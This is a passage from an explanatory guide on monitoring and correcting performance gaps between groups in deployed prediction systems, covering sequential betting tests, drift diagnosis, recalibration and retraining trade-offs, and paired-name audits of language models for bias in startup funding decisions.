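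A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside the system and updates its estimate of the gap after every decision. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that compute an interval for the gap each time, in less than a millisecond. The intervals can be pointwise or uniform. A pointwise interval has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment that the team chose in advance. With uniform intervals, there is a 95% chance that every interval the monitor ever produces contains the true value. Someone who watches the results continuously and acts when they look bad needs uniform intervals.

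A simple bound for a single rate shows how much wider an interval must be to cover every moment. After *n* independent cases, the pointwise interval extends √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)) on either side of the measured rate. To cover every moment, the monitor can use only a small part of δ for each one, for example δ/(*n*(*n* + 1)), since these parts add up to δ. With 480 cases and δ at 5%, the interval grows from ±6.2 to ±12.9 percentage points. Henzinger and colleagues get tighter intervals with more refined mathematics, but their uniform intervals are still always wider than their pointwise ones.

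The guarantees assume that the probabilities governing the system's behaviour stay fixed, which is what "static" means in the title. Where the monitor cannot observe everything that affects a decision, the guarantees also require the system to have run long enough to settle into a stable pattern. These monitors can therefore reliably estimate how large the gap is but not when it changed, because years of old decisions can outweigh a recent shift. The same researchers built another monitor for changing populations, but it provides only pointwise intervals.

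*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that makes such monitors easier to write. The user states a condition in one line, such as a gap in true positive rates above a chosen limit, and the tool plots the rates and marks every violation in red. It can use the full history or a sliding window. When counts are small, it can pull a rate towards an expected value. This steadies the plot but can hide a real problem, as can the shrinkage estimates described earlier. The trigger compares the estimated gap with the limit without accounting for the estimate's uncertainty, so a user with small groups should add a minimum count.

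Baumeister and colleagues applied FairMon to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, which Google has to report to an EU database. Software handled more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, its share often dropped below 80% on weekdays and approached 100% at weekends. With a daily window, the gap between languages would appear to open every Monday and close every Saturday. A team that expects such a pattern should use windows of whole weeks, or compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks.

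### Betting on a gap

Chugg and colleagues designed a test that a team can check after every case without raising the false alarm rate. In the test, a hypothetical gambler who believes the system treats two groups differently bets on each new result.

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of people, one from each group, the gambler chooses a bet λ between −1 and 1. A positive λ is a bet that the system flags group A more often.
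3. The team takes the system's output for the person from A minus its output for the person from B. For yes-or-no flags the difference is 1, 0 or −1.
4. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × difference.
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the team raises an alarm. With α at 5%, that is 20.

With λ at 0.26, wealth might develop as follows.

| Pair | Flagged | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
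| 1 | A only | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 2 | Both | 1 | 1.26 |
| 3 | B only | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 4 | A only | 1.26 | 1.17 |

To test true positive rates instead of flag rates, the team uses only people who turned out to have the outcome.

**Why constant checking is valid.** If the system flags both groups at the same rate, the difference averages zero, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the gambler bets. The game is therefore fair, and no rule for when to stop can make it profitable on average. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 and has a probability *p* of ever getting there. The average final wealth is then at least 20 × *p*, but it cannot exceed the starting wealth of 1, so *p* is at most 5%. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole life of the test, whereas an ordinary 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm only at the one check the team planned.

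The argument requires the gambler to choose λ before seeing the pair. It doesn't require a fixed number of cases or a known baseline.

If the system flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B, the alarm takes roughly 225 pairs to go off. The difference within a pair is 1 with probability 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8) and −1 with probability 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2). Wealth grows fastest when λ is (0.24 − 0.14) / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.26. Its natural logarithm then rises by an average of 0.0133 per pair, and it must rise by 3.0, the logarithm of 20, to trigger the alarm.

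In practice, the gambler doesn't know the best bet in advance. Chugg and colleagues therefore start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair in the direction that would have paid better, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. The first unequal pair moves λ to one of those limits, and later adjustments get smaller. A gambler who has to learn the bet this way builds wealth more slowly than one who knows it from the start, and so usually needs more than 225 pairs.

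In the screening system, a fall in the smaller group's true positive rate from 80% to 70% produces the same percentages of unequal pairs, so detecting it also takes about 225 pairs, or between five and six months at 40 pairs a month. But pairing patients one to one leaves most of the larger group unused. Chugg and colleagues also allow the test to compare averages of batches. If the team compares each patient from the smaller group with the average of 19 from the larger one, the test needs only about 115 comparisons with a bet of 0.5, or three months.

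Adding groups only moderately increases the number of pairs needed. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% across ten groups, the team runs a separate test for each group and raises the alarm limit from 20 to 200. The example then takes about 400 pairs instead of 225.

**Adding a tolerance margin.** Few organisations want an alarm for a gap of one point, so the test can check whether the gap exceeds a margin ε. The gambler plays two games, one for each direction, with multipliers 1 + λ × (A − B − ε) and 1 + λ × (B − A − ε), where λ is never negative. The alarm sounds when the wealth in either game reaches 2/α, which is 40 for α = 0.05. Detection is much slower with a margin than without one. With flag rates of 30% and 20% and a margin of 5 points, even the best fixed bet needs about 1,100 pairs. Halving the distance between the gap and the margin roughly quadruples the time needed,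 so a gap just above the margin can take years to confirm.

**Late changes.** The guarantee still holds if the model or the population changes, as long as the two groups' rates stay equal to each other. But the gambler can lose most of its wealth during a long period with no gap, which delays the alarm when a gap does appear. If both groups have a flag rate of 30% for the first 500 pairs and the gambler keeps betting 0.26, its wealth will typically fall to less than a thousandth of its starting value. If B's rate then drops to 20%, the alarm will take about 780 more pairs. An adaptive gambler loses less because its bets shrink while no gap appears.

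Restarting the game also helps, but the team has to account for the extra chances of a false alarm. It can divide the starting wealth among twelve gamblers, with one starting each month, and raise the alarm when their combined wealth reaches 20. A gambler who starts when the gap opens has to multiply a twelfth of the stake by 240, which takes about 410 pairs. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also uses restarts in a related test for credit-risk models. That test takes the number of defaults each month as given and uses only the information about which loans defaulted, so a recession that raises every borrower's risk in step doesn't set it off.

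Chugg and colleagues do not guarantee that their method will detect a gap that opens and then closes again. An alarm also does not establish when the gap began or how large it is, so the team needs an interval for that.

### Tests of the methods

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was sometimes faster, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. Correcting for the repetition usually made it slower than the betting test. When they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected tests often exceeded the intended false alarm rate, while the betting test stayed within it.

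*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) ran a closer comparison on a different problem, detecting when a language model that grades another system's answers has changed its standards. The gap was between the model's grades and human grades, not between groups of people, but the statistics are similar. The comparison used 60 simulated streams for each of two datasets. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed for one dataset and 67% for the other.

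A betting test raised false alarms in only 3% of streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative sum chart, raised them in 3% on one dataset and 8% on the other, but Li first had to set its limit using 60 further streams known to contain no change. The two methods differed most on a subtle real change, a switch to a newer version of the grading model. The betting test detected it in 97% and 83% of streams on the two datasets, while Page–Hinkley detected it in 8% and 40%. Li designed the betting monitor, and these results do not prove that it would do as well on gaps between groups with few cases.

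Another of Li's results supports monitoring each group separately. When answers got slightly worse on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, but monitors for individual topics did, using the same number of expensive grades.

The study also offers a way to check the people or programs that supply the outcomes. Li kept a fixed set of answers with human grades and had the grading model rescore them at regular intervals. The answers never changed, so any shift in their scores had to come from the grader. With 200 such answers, one rescored after every five new items, the monitor identified the version change in all 60 streams on one dataset and 50 on the other. With 50 answers rescored a quarter as often, it identified the change in only four streams on each dataset. A hospital could do the same by mixing old images into its experts' monthly reviews. If the experts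 now find disease in images they once called healthy, a change in the measured gap may come from a change in their standards rather than in the system.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested a method that can also conclude that a gap is acceptable. After each case, it calculates how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above the margin, divided by how well they fit the best explanation with a gap within it. It stops when the logarithm of this ratio rises above 2.77, which indicates a gap above the margin, or falls below −1.56, which indicates a gap within it. The researchers designed the method for outside auditors who can only query a system, but a monitoring team could apply it to its own records.

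With a margin of 5 points, the method needed about 200 cases on average to reject a flag-rate gap of 17 points. For gaps of about 9 points, it needed about 2,400, and 25% to 30% of runs were still inconclusive after 4,000. Gaps in true positive rates were harder to detect. For gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive, even though the pool held 3,362 people with the outcome. When the true gap was under one point, the method correctly accepted it in 18 of 20 runs and wrongly rejected it in the other two. Its stopping thresholds come from a simpler kind of test, so unlike the betting test, it has no proven limit on false alarms.

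### Matching the method to the volume of data

Whether a change in the gap can be detected depends mainly on how many people in the smallest group count towards the measure each month. The precision figures below assume a true positive rate of 80% and a comparison group 19 times as large.

| People with the outcome in the smallest group, per month | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 | Flag rates and expert review of individual cases | A full year measures the gap only to about ±10 points |
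| About 40 | Cumulative sum chart or betting test, with an interval for the year | One month gives ±12.7 points, but evidence from several months can reveal a 10-point gap |
| About 250 | Monthly windows with intervals, plus a cumulative sum chart for smaller changes | One month gives about ±5 points |
| About 4,000 | Weekly windows, adaptive windows or a runtime monitor | One week gives about ±2.5 points |

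At around 40 cases, the choice between the chart and the betting test depends on what a false alarm would lead to. A cumulative sum chart will eventually raise one, which is acceptable if the team would only spend an afternoon checking records. A betting test is better when an alarm would stop the system or go to a regulator, because the chance of it ever raising a false alarm stays below a stated limit. The team should name one method as the official alarm in its plan, because running four and reacting to whichever sounds first is repeated testing without a correction.

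The team also has to add the wait for outcomes to every delay in this section. If doctors need six months to establish who had the disease, and the method takes three months to detect a gap, the team will learn of the gap nine months after it opened.

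## Finding the cause of a gap and correcting it

An alarm means a gap has probably grown, but the right response depends on the cause. For example, retraining a model on data from a faulty feed would build the fault into the model.

### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with causes that are quick to check and that, if missed, would make the later checks unreliable. In the eye screening example, the team could work through five such causes.

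1. A data fault. The team looks for missing values, changed codes and new equipment in each group. It also reruns stored images through the live system. If an old image now gets a different score, the software has changed.
2. A change in who is served. Within each group, the team compares patients' ages, other illnesses and clinics with those at the baseline.
3. A change in how features relate to outcomes. The team takes patients with similar scores and compares how often they have the disease now and how often they had it before.
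4. A change in labels. Experts regrade a mix of old and new images without knowing the dates.
5. A change in how staff use the output. The team compares what staff did for patients with similar scores. If nurses now prevent more illness in one group, more of that group's flags will look like false alarms.

The last three causes can look identical in the records, because each changes how often people with a given score have the recorded outcome. A finding at step 3 is therefore provisional until the team completes steps 4 and 5.

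*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) investigates a score that ranks more than five million US veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Among the tenth of patients ranked at highest risk, precision fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for those from 2020. Nineteen inputs had shifted, many of them measures of clinic visits and hospital stays. The researchers retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, but this did not reduce the decline.

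A simpler explanation is that the outcome rate fell, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score still placed a tenth of patients in the high-risk group, and that group still included about 48% of those who had the outcome. Those figures alone would reduce precision to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues mention that quarantine may have kept people out of hospital. If so, part of the change was in the label, because some people who would previously have been admitted were ill at home. The study did not report results by group, but precision would have fallen most in any group whose admissions fell most.

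### Splitting a change among its causes

A short calculation can separate a change in who is served from a change in error rates for similar people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write it as the sum of two parts:

change in error = (old error rates on the new mix − old error rates on the old mix) + (new error rates on the new mix − old error rates on the new mix)

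Suppose the screening system makes more mistakes on patients with cataracts, which blur the image, and that these patients become more common in the smaller group.

| | Share before | Share after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cataract | 80% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Cataract | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Whole group | 100% | 100% | 8% | 15% |

With the new mix of patients and the old error rates, the group's error rate would be 11%. The change in mix therefore explains 3 of the 7 points, and higher error rates among patients with cataracts explain the other 4. To explain a change in the gap, the team does the same calculation for the other group and subtracts one set of results from the other.

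The split depends partly on the order of the calculation. Changing the error rates first would attribute 2 points to error rates and 5 to the mix of patients. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead compares old and new error rates on kinds of cases that occur in both periods. This also avoids guessing how the system would have performed in the earlier period on kinds of patients it had not seen. Neither method can account for features that nobody recorded. If the new patients have denser cataracts and density wasn't recorded, the calculation will count the effect as a change in error rates, although it comes from a change in who is served.

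Changes within a group can also cancel out. Singh and colleagues therefore test whether either cause has raised errors by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. If so, a second test checks whether a change in a few features could explain the increase. A feature remains a possible cause unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset may leave an expert with many features to check. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) offers another method for finding the few features whose relation to the outcome has changed.

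Some methods also require a diagram of which variables cause which. In a simulation for *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), only the relation between features and outcomes had changed. The paper's method attributed the gap to that relation alone when given the correct diagram, but split it between two causes when given the wrong one.

### Whether a gap means unfairness

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists use a similar calculation, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain income gaps between groups. Applying it to error rates raises the question of whether a gap is unfair if differences between the groups' members explain it.

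In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally across groups. As an illustration, a hypothetical model correctly predicts each person's risk, which is either 20% or 60%, and flags everyone above 50%. Each group has 1,000 members.

| | Group A | Group B |
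|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People at 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| People with the disease | 400 | 280 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

The model treats people with the same risk identically, yet the true positive rates differ by 32 percentage points. Raising B's rate to 75% would require flagging another 450 people at 20% risk, 360 of them wrongly.

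Pfohl and colleagues also suggest comparing the groups after weighting them to have the same mix of people. If each high-risk member of B counts as 2.5 people and each low-risk member as 0.625, B's true positive rate becomes 75% and the gap disappears. If a gap remained, something other than the mix would have to explain it.

The expected size of a gap also depends on what causes what. Suppose a disease causes the features the model uses and looks the same in both groups, but is more common in one. A model that does not use group membership should then have the same true positive rate in both groups and the same false positive rate in both, so a gap in either rate would be a warning.

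Equal performance can be just as misleading. The health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients but underestimated Black patients' needs. The way people enter a dataset can also hide a problem. If entry depends only on their features or group, the best model for each group will still work in the wider population. It may not if entry depends on both outcome and group, for example because members of one group reach a clinic only once they are ill. Testing on more records from the same source will not reveal the problem.

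These arguments depend on the assumption that accurate prediction serves every group, which may be false if help is scarce or the prediction leads to punishment. Lee and colleagues agree that a gap is not automatically harm, but they want hospitals to investigate it before its cause is known. They distinguish between a difference in performance, a safety signal (a difference that could plausibly contribute to harm) and documented harm to patients. Investigating early seems the better rule for practice. In the example, the model misses 160 of the 280 people in B who have the disease. Knowing why does not help them, but it might lead the hospital to look for a test that tells B's lower-risk members apart.

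### Choosing a correction

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the data | A field, code or device is faulty | Earlier wrong decisions go uncorrected |
| Recalibration | Scores are too high or low but rank people well | One adjustment for everyone neglects a small group |
| Group thresholds | The model is sound but one cut-off produces a harmful gap | Legal challenge and extra errors |
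| New data | A group has too few cases or poor labels | Delay, and more of the same bias if labels stay poor |
| Retraining | The relation between features and outcomes has changed lastingly | New gaps and unstable predictions |
| Narrower use | The system is unreliable for people whom staff can identify | Those people lose its benefits |
| Retirement | No correction makes the system safe or useful enough | The replacement may be worse |

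**Recalibration** adjusts the scores and leaves the underlying model alone. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, use this form:

new risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × score)))

If the score is the logarithm of the predicted odds, *a* moves every prediction up or down and *b* spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of disease for a set of people, a tenth of whom belong to a small group. If 30% of the small group's members in this set have the disease and 20% of the others do, the overall rate is 21%. A shared recalibration would then give everyone in the set 21%, which is 9 points too low for the small group and slightly too high for the rest. Giving the small group its own *a* of 0.54 would raise its predictions from 20% to 30%, and from 10% to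 16%.

Frequent updates can fit the model to noise, especially when few outcomes come from the group. Feng and colleagues' method limits how much worse the updated predictions can be than the original model's, but only on average across all patients. Recalibration also normally leaves the ranking within a group unchanged. A shared recalibration of the veterans' score that Kolla and colleagues studied would therefore not change which patients are flagged, because the same patients would remain in the top tenth.

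Few of these corrections have evidence from practice. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies published by October 2024. It rated the evidence as preliminary in 11 studies and clinically validated in five. None of the 16 had tested a correction in live use. One of the five recalibrated two established risk scores for groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. It used data on more than a million people for each score, and each group had at least 5,000 members, far more than most organisations could find.

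**Group thresholds**, meaning separate cut-offs for each group, require no access to the model's internals, but they make a person's group part of the decision, which can be unlawful discrimination. In the United States, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. An organisation should get legal advice on each use before adopting group thresholds.

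Narla tested a tool that chooses such thresholds to equalise flag rates. Where the original gap was above 20 points, the tool narrowed it in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Where the gap was below 5 points, the tool widened it in three of four. In agricultural lending, one gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Four of the five failures at large gaps disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. The fifth disappeared when the tool chose thresholds using cases the model had not been trained on. So an organisation should first measure the gap using only groups that are large enough, and leave a small gap alone unless it does harm. This evidence comes from one tool and includes only four small gaps.

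The loss of accuracy also varied widely. On data about law students, the tool removed 96% to 97% of the gap in all three models, but accuracy fell by 1 point in one model and by about 15 points in the other two.

**New data and retraining** help when the training data has too few examples from a group or when the world has changed since the model was trained. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. A team still has to decide which data to retrain on.

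In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared strategies on records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would have several episodes of very high blood sugar. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Training data | By sex | By age | By caregiver's education | By family income |
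|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only, no retraining | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch of data consistently widened gaps, but this strategy had the smallest gap by sex. The clearer finding is that retraining on all past data, or a sample of it, gave smaller gaps for every attribute than not retraining. Models retrained in these two ways also ranked patients by risk slightly better, scoring about 0.64 or 0.65 against 0.59 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. All the models were weak, and with so few patients the smaller differences may be noise.

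*TRACE* (2026) proposes a score for deciding whether a retrained model should replace the old one. The score covers overall performance, so a team would still need to compare the models group by group.

### Narrowing a gap by serving one group worse

A gap can shrink because the better-served group gets worse service. Suppose the screening system finds 80% of cases in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one. Each month, 760 people in the larger group and 40 in the smaller one have the disease. Raising the larger group's cut-off until its rate falls to 70% closes the gap, but the system then misses 76 more cases a month in that group and finds no more in the smaller one. Lowering the smaller group's cut-off until its rate reaches 80% also closes the gap, and finds four more cases a month, though it adds some false alarms.

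If a report gave only the gap, the two corrections would look equally good. Worse service for one group is defensible only if the other group gains from it, for example by receiving scarce appointments.

A correction sometimes leaves every group worse off on an important measure. One of Narla's models originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the correction, the rates were almost equal because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter. It had previously predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and about 20% actually defaulted. The tool also chose cut-offs based on a different measure of accuracy, which may explain some of the increase.

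In an example from Ceross and Zhu, models predicted employment from US census data. Compared with leaving the models unchanged, regular updates reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted the same records by the number of people each represented, the updates appeared to widen the gap by 0.53 points.

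### Ten years of updates to surgical risk models

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked gaps in model performance between patient groups across 1,739,666 surgical cases at US veterans' facilities. They trained models on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with white patients. The models did not use race or ethnicity.

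The researchers followed two versions of each model and left one unchanged. For the other, a program used adaptive windows to track calibration for all patients together. When calibration worsened, the program either kept the model as it was or recalibrated it in one of three ways. Over the ten years it recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, but never retrained them.

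There were gaps from the start, and which group had the better result depended on the measure. The pneumonia model's accuracy was 9 points higher for women than for men, but its true positive rate was 18 points lower. Fewer women had pneumonia, so the model could be right about most women while missing many who became ill. The gaps then changed in different ways.

| Gap | Unchanged model | Updated model |
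|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Widened |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

In their discussion of the result in the third row, Davis and colleagues credit the updates with some improvement, but their statistical test showed no difference between the two versions. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both racial groups, but further for Black patients. Updating helped both groups but did not close the gap. The readmission model got worse overall, while its gaps by race stayed stable.

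The last row shows why a narrower gap is not always better. In the unchanged pneumonia model, the gap narrowed because calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, who had started with slightly worse calibration. Recalibration improved predictions more for men than for women, which kept the gap open. Davis and colleagues count this as a case where updating restored a gap, but choosing the unchanged model for its smaller gap would have given men worse predictions without helping women.

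Updating also involved trade-offs within a single model. It restored the readmission model's accuracy but pushed its true positive rate below the original 69%.

The study is exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without fully correcting for multiple comparisons, and women made up only about 9% of cases. They also had too few patients of other races to analyse. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that maintaining a model for all patients together will keep the gaps between groups under control.

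### Judging whether an update narrowed a gap

The fairest way to judge an update is to run the old and new models on the same cases, none of which were used for training or for deciding on the update. This comparison can still understate a change in the gap, because chance inflates small absolute gaps more than large ones. In the earlier example from Ceross and Zhu, a true rise of 5 points appeared as 3.05 points on average. With 25 and 100 relevant cases from the two groups instead of 500 and 2,000, it would appear as less than 1 point.

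Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits of regularly updated models, with 1,250 cases in each of ten periods. In each audit, they recorded a change in the gap between true positive rates only if the whole 95% interval for the change lay more than half a point from zero. They calculated this interval in three ways from the same data. The percentile method takes the interval directly from the bootstrap results, the basic method reflects that interval around the estimate, and the third applies the basic method to smaller resamples.

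| Interval method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | False reductions among them | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 0 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 13 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 508 | 64 | 20 | 1,428 |

The methods that reached more conclusions also got a larger share of them wrong, about 10% to 11% instead of 4%. In eight of the 20 false reductions in the last row, the gap had grown by more than half a point. In one audit, the estimated change was a fall of 1.9 points, but the true change was a rise of 2.1.

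The percentile method is not always reliable either. In the example with a true rise of 5 points, its intervals contained the true figure in only 12% of audits, although it never produced a finding of change in the wrong direction. An auditor should therefore choose the method and margin in advance, justify both, and accept that many audits will be inconclusive. Ceross and Zhu also ask auditors to report each group's error rates under both models, which would show whether a gap narrowed only because one group did worse.

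### Restricting or retiring a system

If a correction fails or would take too long, the organisation has to decide whether to keep using the system. Lee and colleagues recommend a formal review after a serious incident, a breach of a preset limit, or a cluster of similar errors, delays or complaints. They also recommend that every organisation name in advance the person or body that can restrict, pause or retire the system. Before an update goes live, the organisation should record the conditions for returning to the previous version.

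Restricting a system's use makes sense when the problem affects people or settings that staff can recognise. In Lee and colleagues' example of an X-ray system, a hospital has too few cases from one group to estimate the system's error rate for that group. The hospital could have radiologists review the group's images more closely, or stop the system from deciding which of them are urgent. Either measure protects patients only if the hospital has enough radiologists; otherwise, the group may wait longer.

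Software that withholds uncertain predictions can also affect groups unequally. Bilionis and colleagues tested a rule that sent unusual cases to a clinician. The rule withheld more than a tenth of weekly predictions for 8.4% of patients from lower-income families and 5.3% of those from higher-income families. A team that restricts a system should therefore monitor who loses access to it and what happens to them.

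Pausing the system is appropriate when its errors could cause serious harm before the team finds the cause. Retiring it is better if it still harms a group after correction or no longer performs its main task well enough to justify its use. In either case, the organisation should compare the system with whatever would replace it, using the same measures and groups. Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot after reweighting failed, and returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

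## Testing language models that change after an audit

Most of the systems described so far return a score or a flag, and the organisation that uses them decides when to change them. A general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, writes text in reply to almost any request. Many organisations use such a model over the internet, where their software sends a request that names the model and the model's provider returns the answer.

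An organisation that uses another company's language model usually cannot check the training data for coverage, because it has no access to them. If the model writes references or gives advice, it produces text rather than flags that can be counted, so someone has to grade the text. The same model may also draft letters and rank job applicants, and testers learn little about one use by testing the other. The provider can change or withdraw the model at any time, so an audit may describe a version that is no longer available.

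### The paired test

An auditor can still run a paired test, which means sending the model two cases that are identical except for a name or a stated attribute, such as sex, and comparing the answers. Researchers have long used this method to study discrimination by human employers. The auditor doesn't need to know the true outcomes, because both cases should get the same answer, whatever the right answer is.

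Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide which applicants to interview. The test has these steps.

1. Collect 200 realistic applications and remove the names.
2. Choose several names for each group, and ask people what each name suggests to them.
3. Make two versions of each application that differ only in the name and the matching pronouns.
4. Send each version ten times, in random order and in a new conversation each time, because a language model can answer the same request differently on different runs.
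5. Keep every answer, including refusals and answers in the wrong format.
6. For each application, subtract the share of runs that recommend an interview for one version from the share for the other. Average the 200 differences.

Suppose an auditor tests each of 200 applications with both a man's name and a woman's name, and the model recommends the men for interview 3 percentage points more often on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points across applications, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 20/√200, or 2.8 points, either way. Putting men's names on one set of 200 applications and women's names on another would add noise from differences between the applications. If interview rates had a standard deviation of 40 points, the interval would extend 7.8 points either way.

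Adding applications usually helps more than adding runs. If half of the variance in the differences comes from randomness in the answers, sending each version 100 times instead of ten narrows the interval to ±2.1 points. Doubling the number of applications instead narrows it to ±2.0 points with a fifth as many requests.

Step 5 is necessary because failure rates can differ between groups. In a study of startup funding, *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that one model broke the required format in 0.73% of cases with minority names and 0.27% of cases with majority names. Discarding those answers would have biased the comparison.

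A name can also suggest age, class or religion. Facchini's French founders included Françoise Thomas and Michel Bernard, while the White American ones included Connor Smith and Tanner Johnson. The French names may suggest older people, so a difference between the groups could partly reflect age. Facchini generated the names with ChatGPT and did not check how people perceive them. Using several names per group reduces the influence of any one name. The analysis still has to treat the names as a small sample, however many requests the auditor sends. In Facchini's data, leaving out a single name could reverse a small effect.

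Stating the attribute directly avoids this ambiguity, but real applications rarely state it, and the model may react to the statement itself. The auditor should also use the instructions the organisation actually gives the model. Facchini cites research in which telling a model to ignore discrimination-related content widened a racial gap.

A paired test cannot detect bias that works through real differences between people's cases. Suppose the model is 30 percentage points less likely to recommend applicants for interview if they have had a career break, and 40% of women and 10% of men have had one. The model would recommend women 9 percentage points less often than men, but swapping the names on applications would not reveal this. To find the gap, the employer has to compare recommendations for its real applicants by group. It can then add a career break to otherwise identical applications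 to measure the effect, and decide whether a break is a good reason to reject someone.

The result also depends on what a test counts. In research by Botelho and Wang that Facchini cites, GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win. Counting only last places would have made these founders appear to have an advantage.

### A startup screening test over 13 months

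Facchini used this kind of test to find out how long an audit result lasts. In each request, Facchini described a startup and its founder, and asked the model to decide, as a venture capitalist, whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 216 profiles covered two sexes, six origin groups, three names for each combination of sex and origin, two levels of university prestige and three university countries. Facchini sent each profile 25 times, which made 5,400 requests for each model and pitch.

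| Round | Models | Pitches | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The 248,400 requests went to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. In all 16 runs on the main pitch, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money on average than founders from Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini calls this difference the elite premium but does not claim it is unfair, because education is not a protected attribute and investors may have a business reason to value it. Women also received more than men on average in all 16 runs.

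Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Facchini sent it identical text in both years. The elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and an advantage for French names over White American ones disappeared. A joint test of nine effects, including those of sex, origin and university country, indicated that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But no single effect had clearly changed once the analysis accounted for the small number of names and for testing nine effects.

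A repeat five weeks later found no detectable change, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the difference over the year, but one repeat is not enough to measure that variation. Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model produced the answers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced the model offered under that name.

**Successor models.** Facchini compared four older models with the ones their providers offered in September 2026. In the joint test, the pattern of effects differed between the older and newer model in every pair. The table gives the elite premium, counting a refusal to invest as zero euros.

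| Provider | Older model | Successor | Evidence of a change in the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | Not significant after correction |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | Not significant after full correction |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | Significant |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | No clear change |

The bias also changed form in DeepSeek's models. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to €9,403. An audit of the amounts alone would have shown an improvement.

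Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day. In the other three pairs, a year passed between the tests, so the difference in results may partly reflect changes unrelated to the new model.

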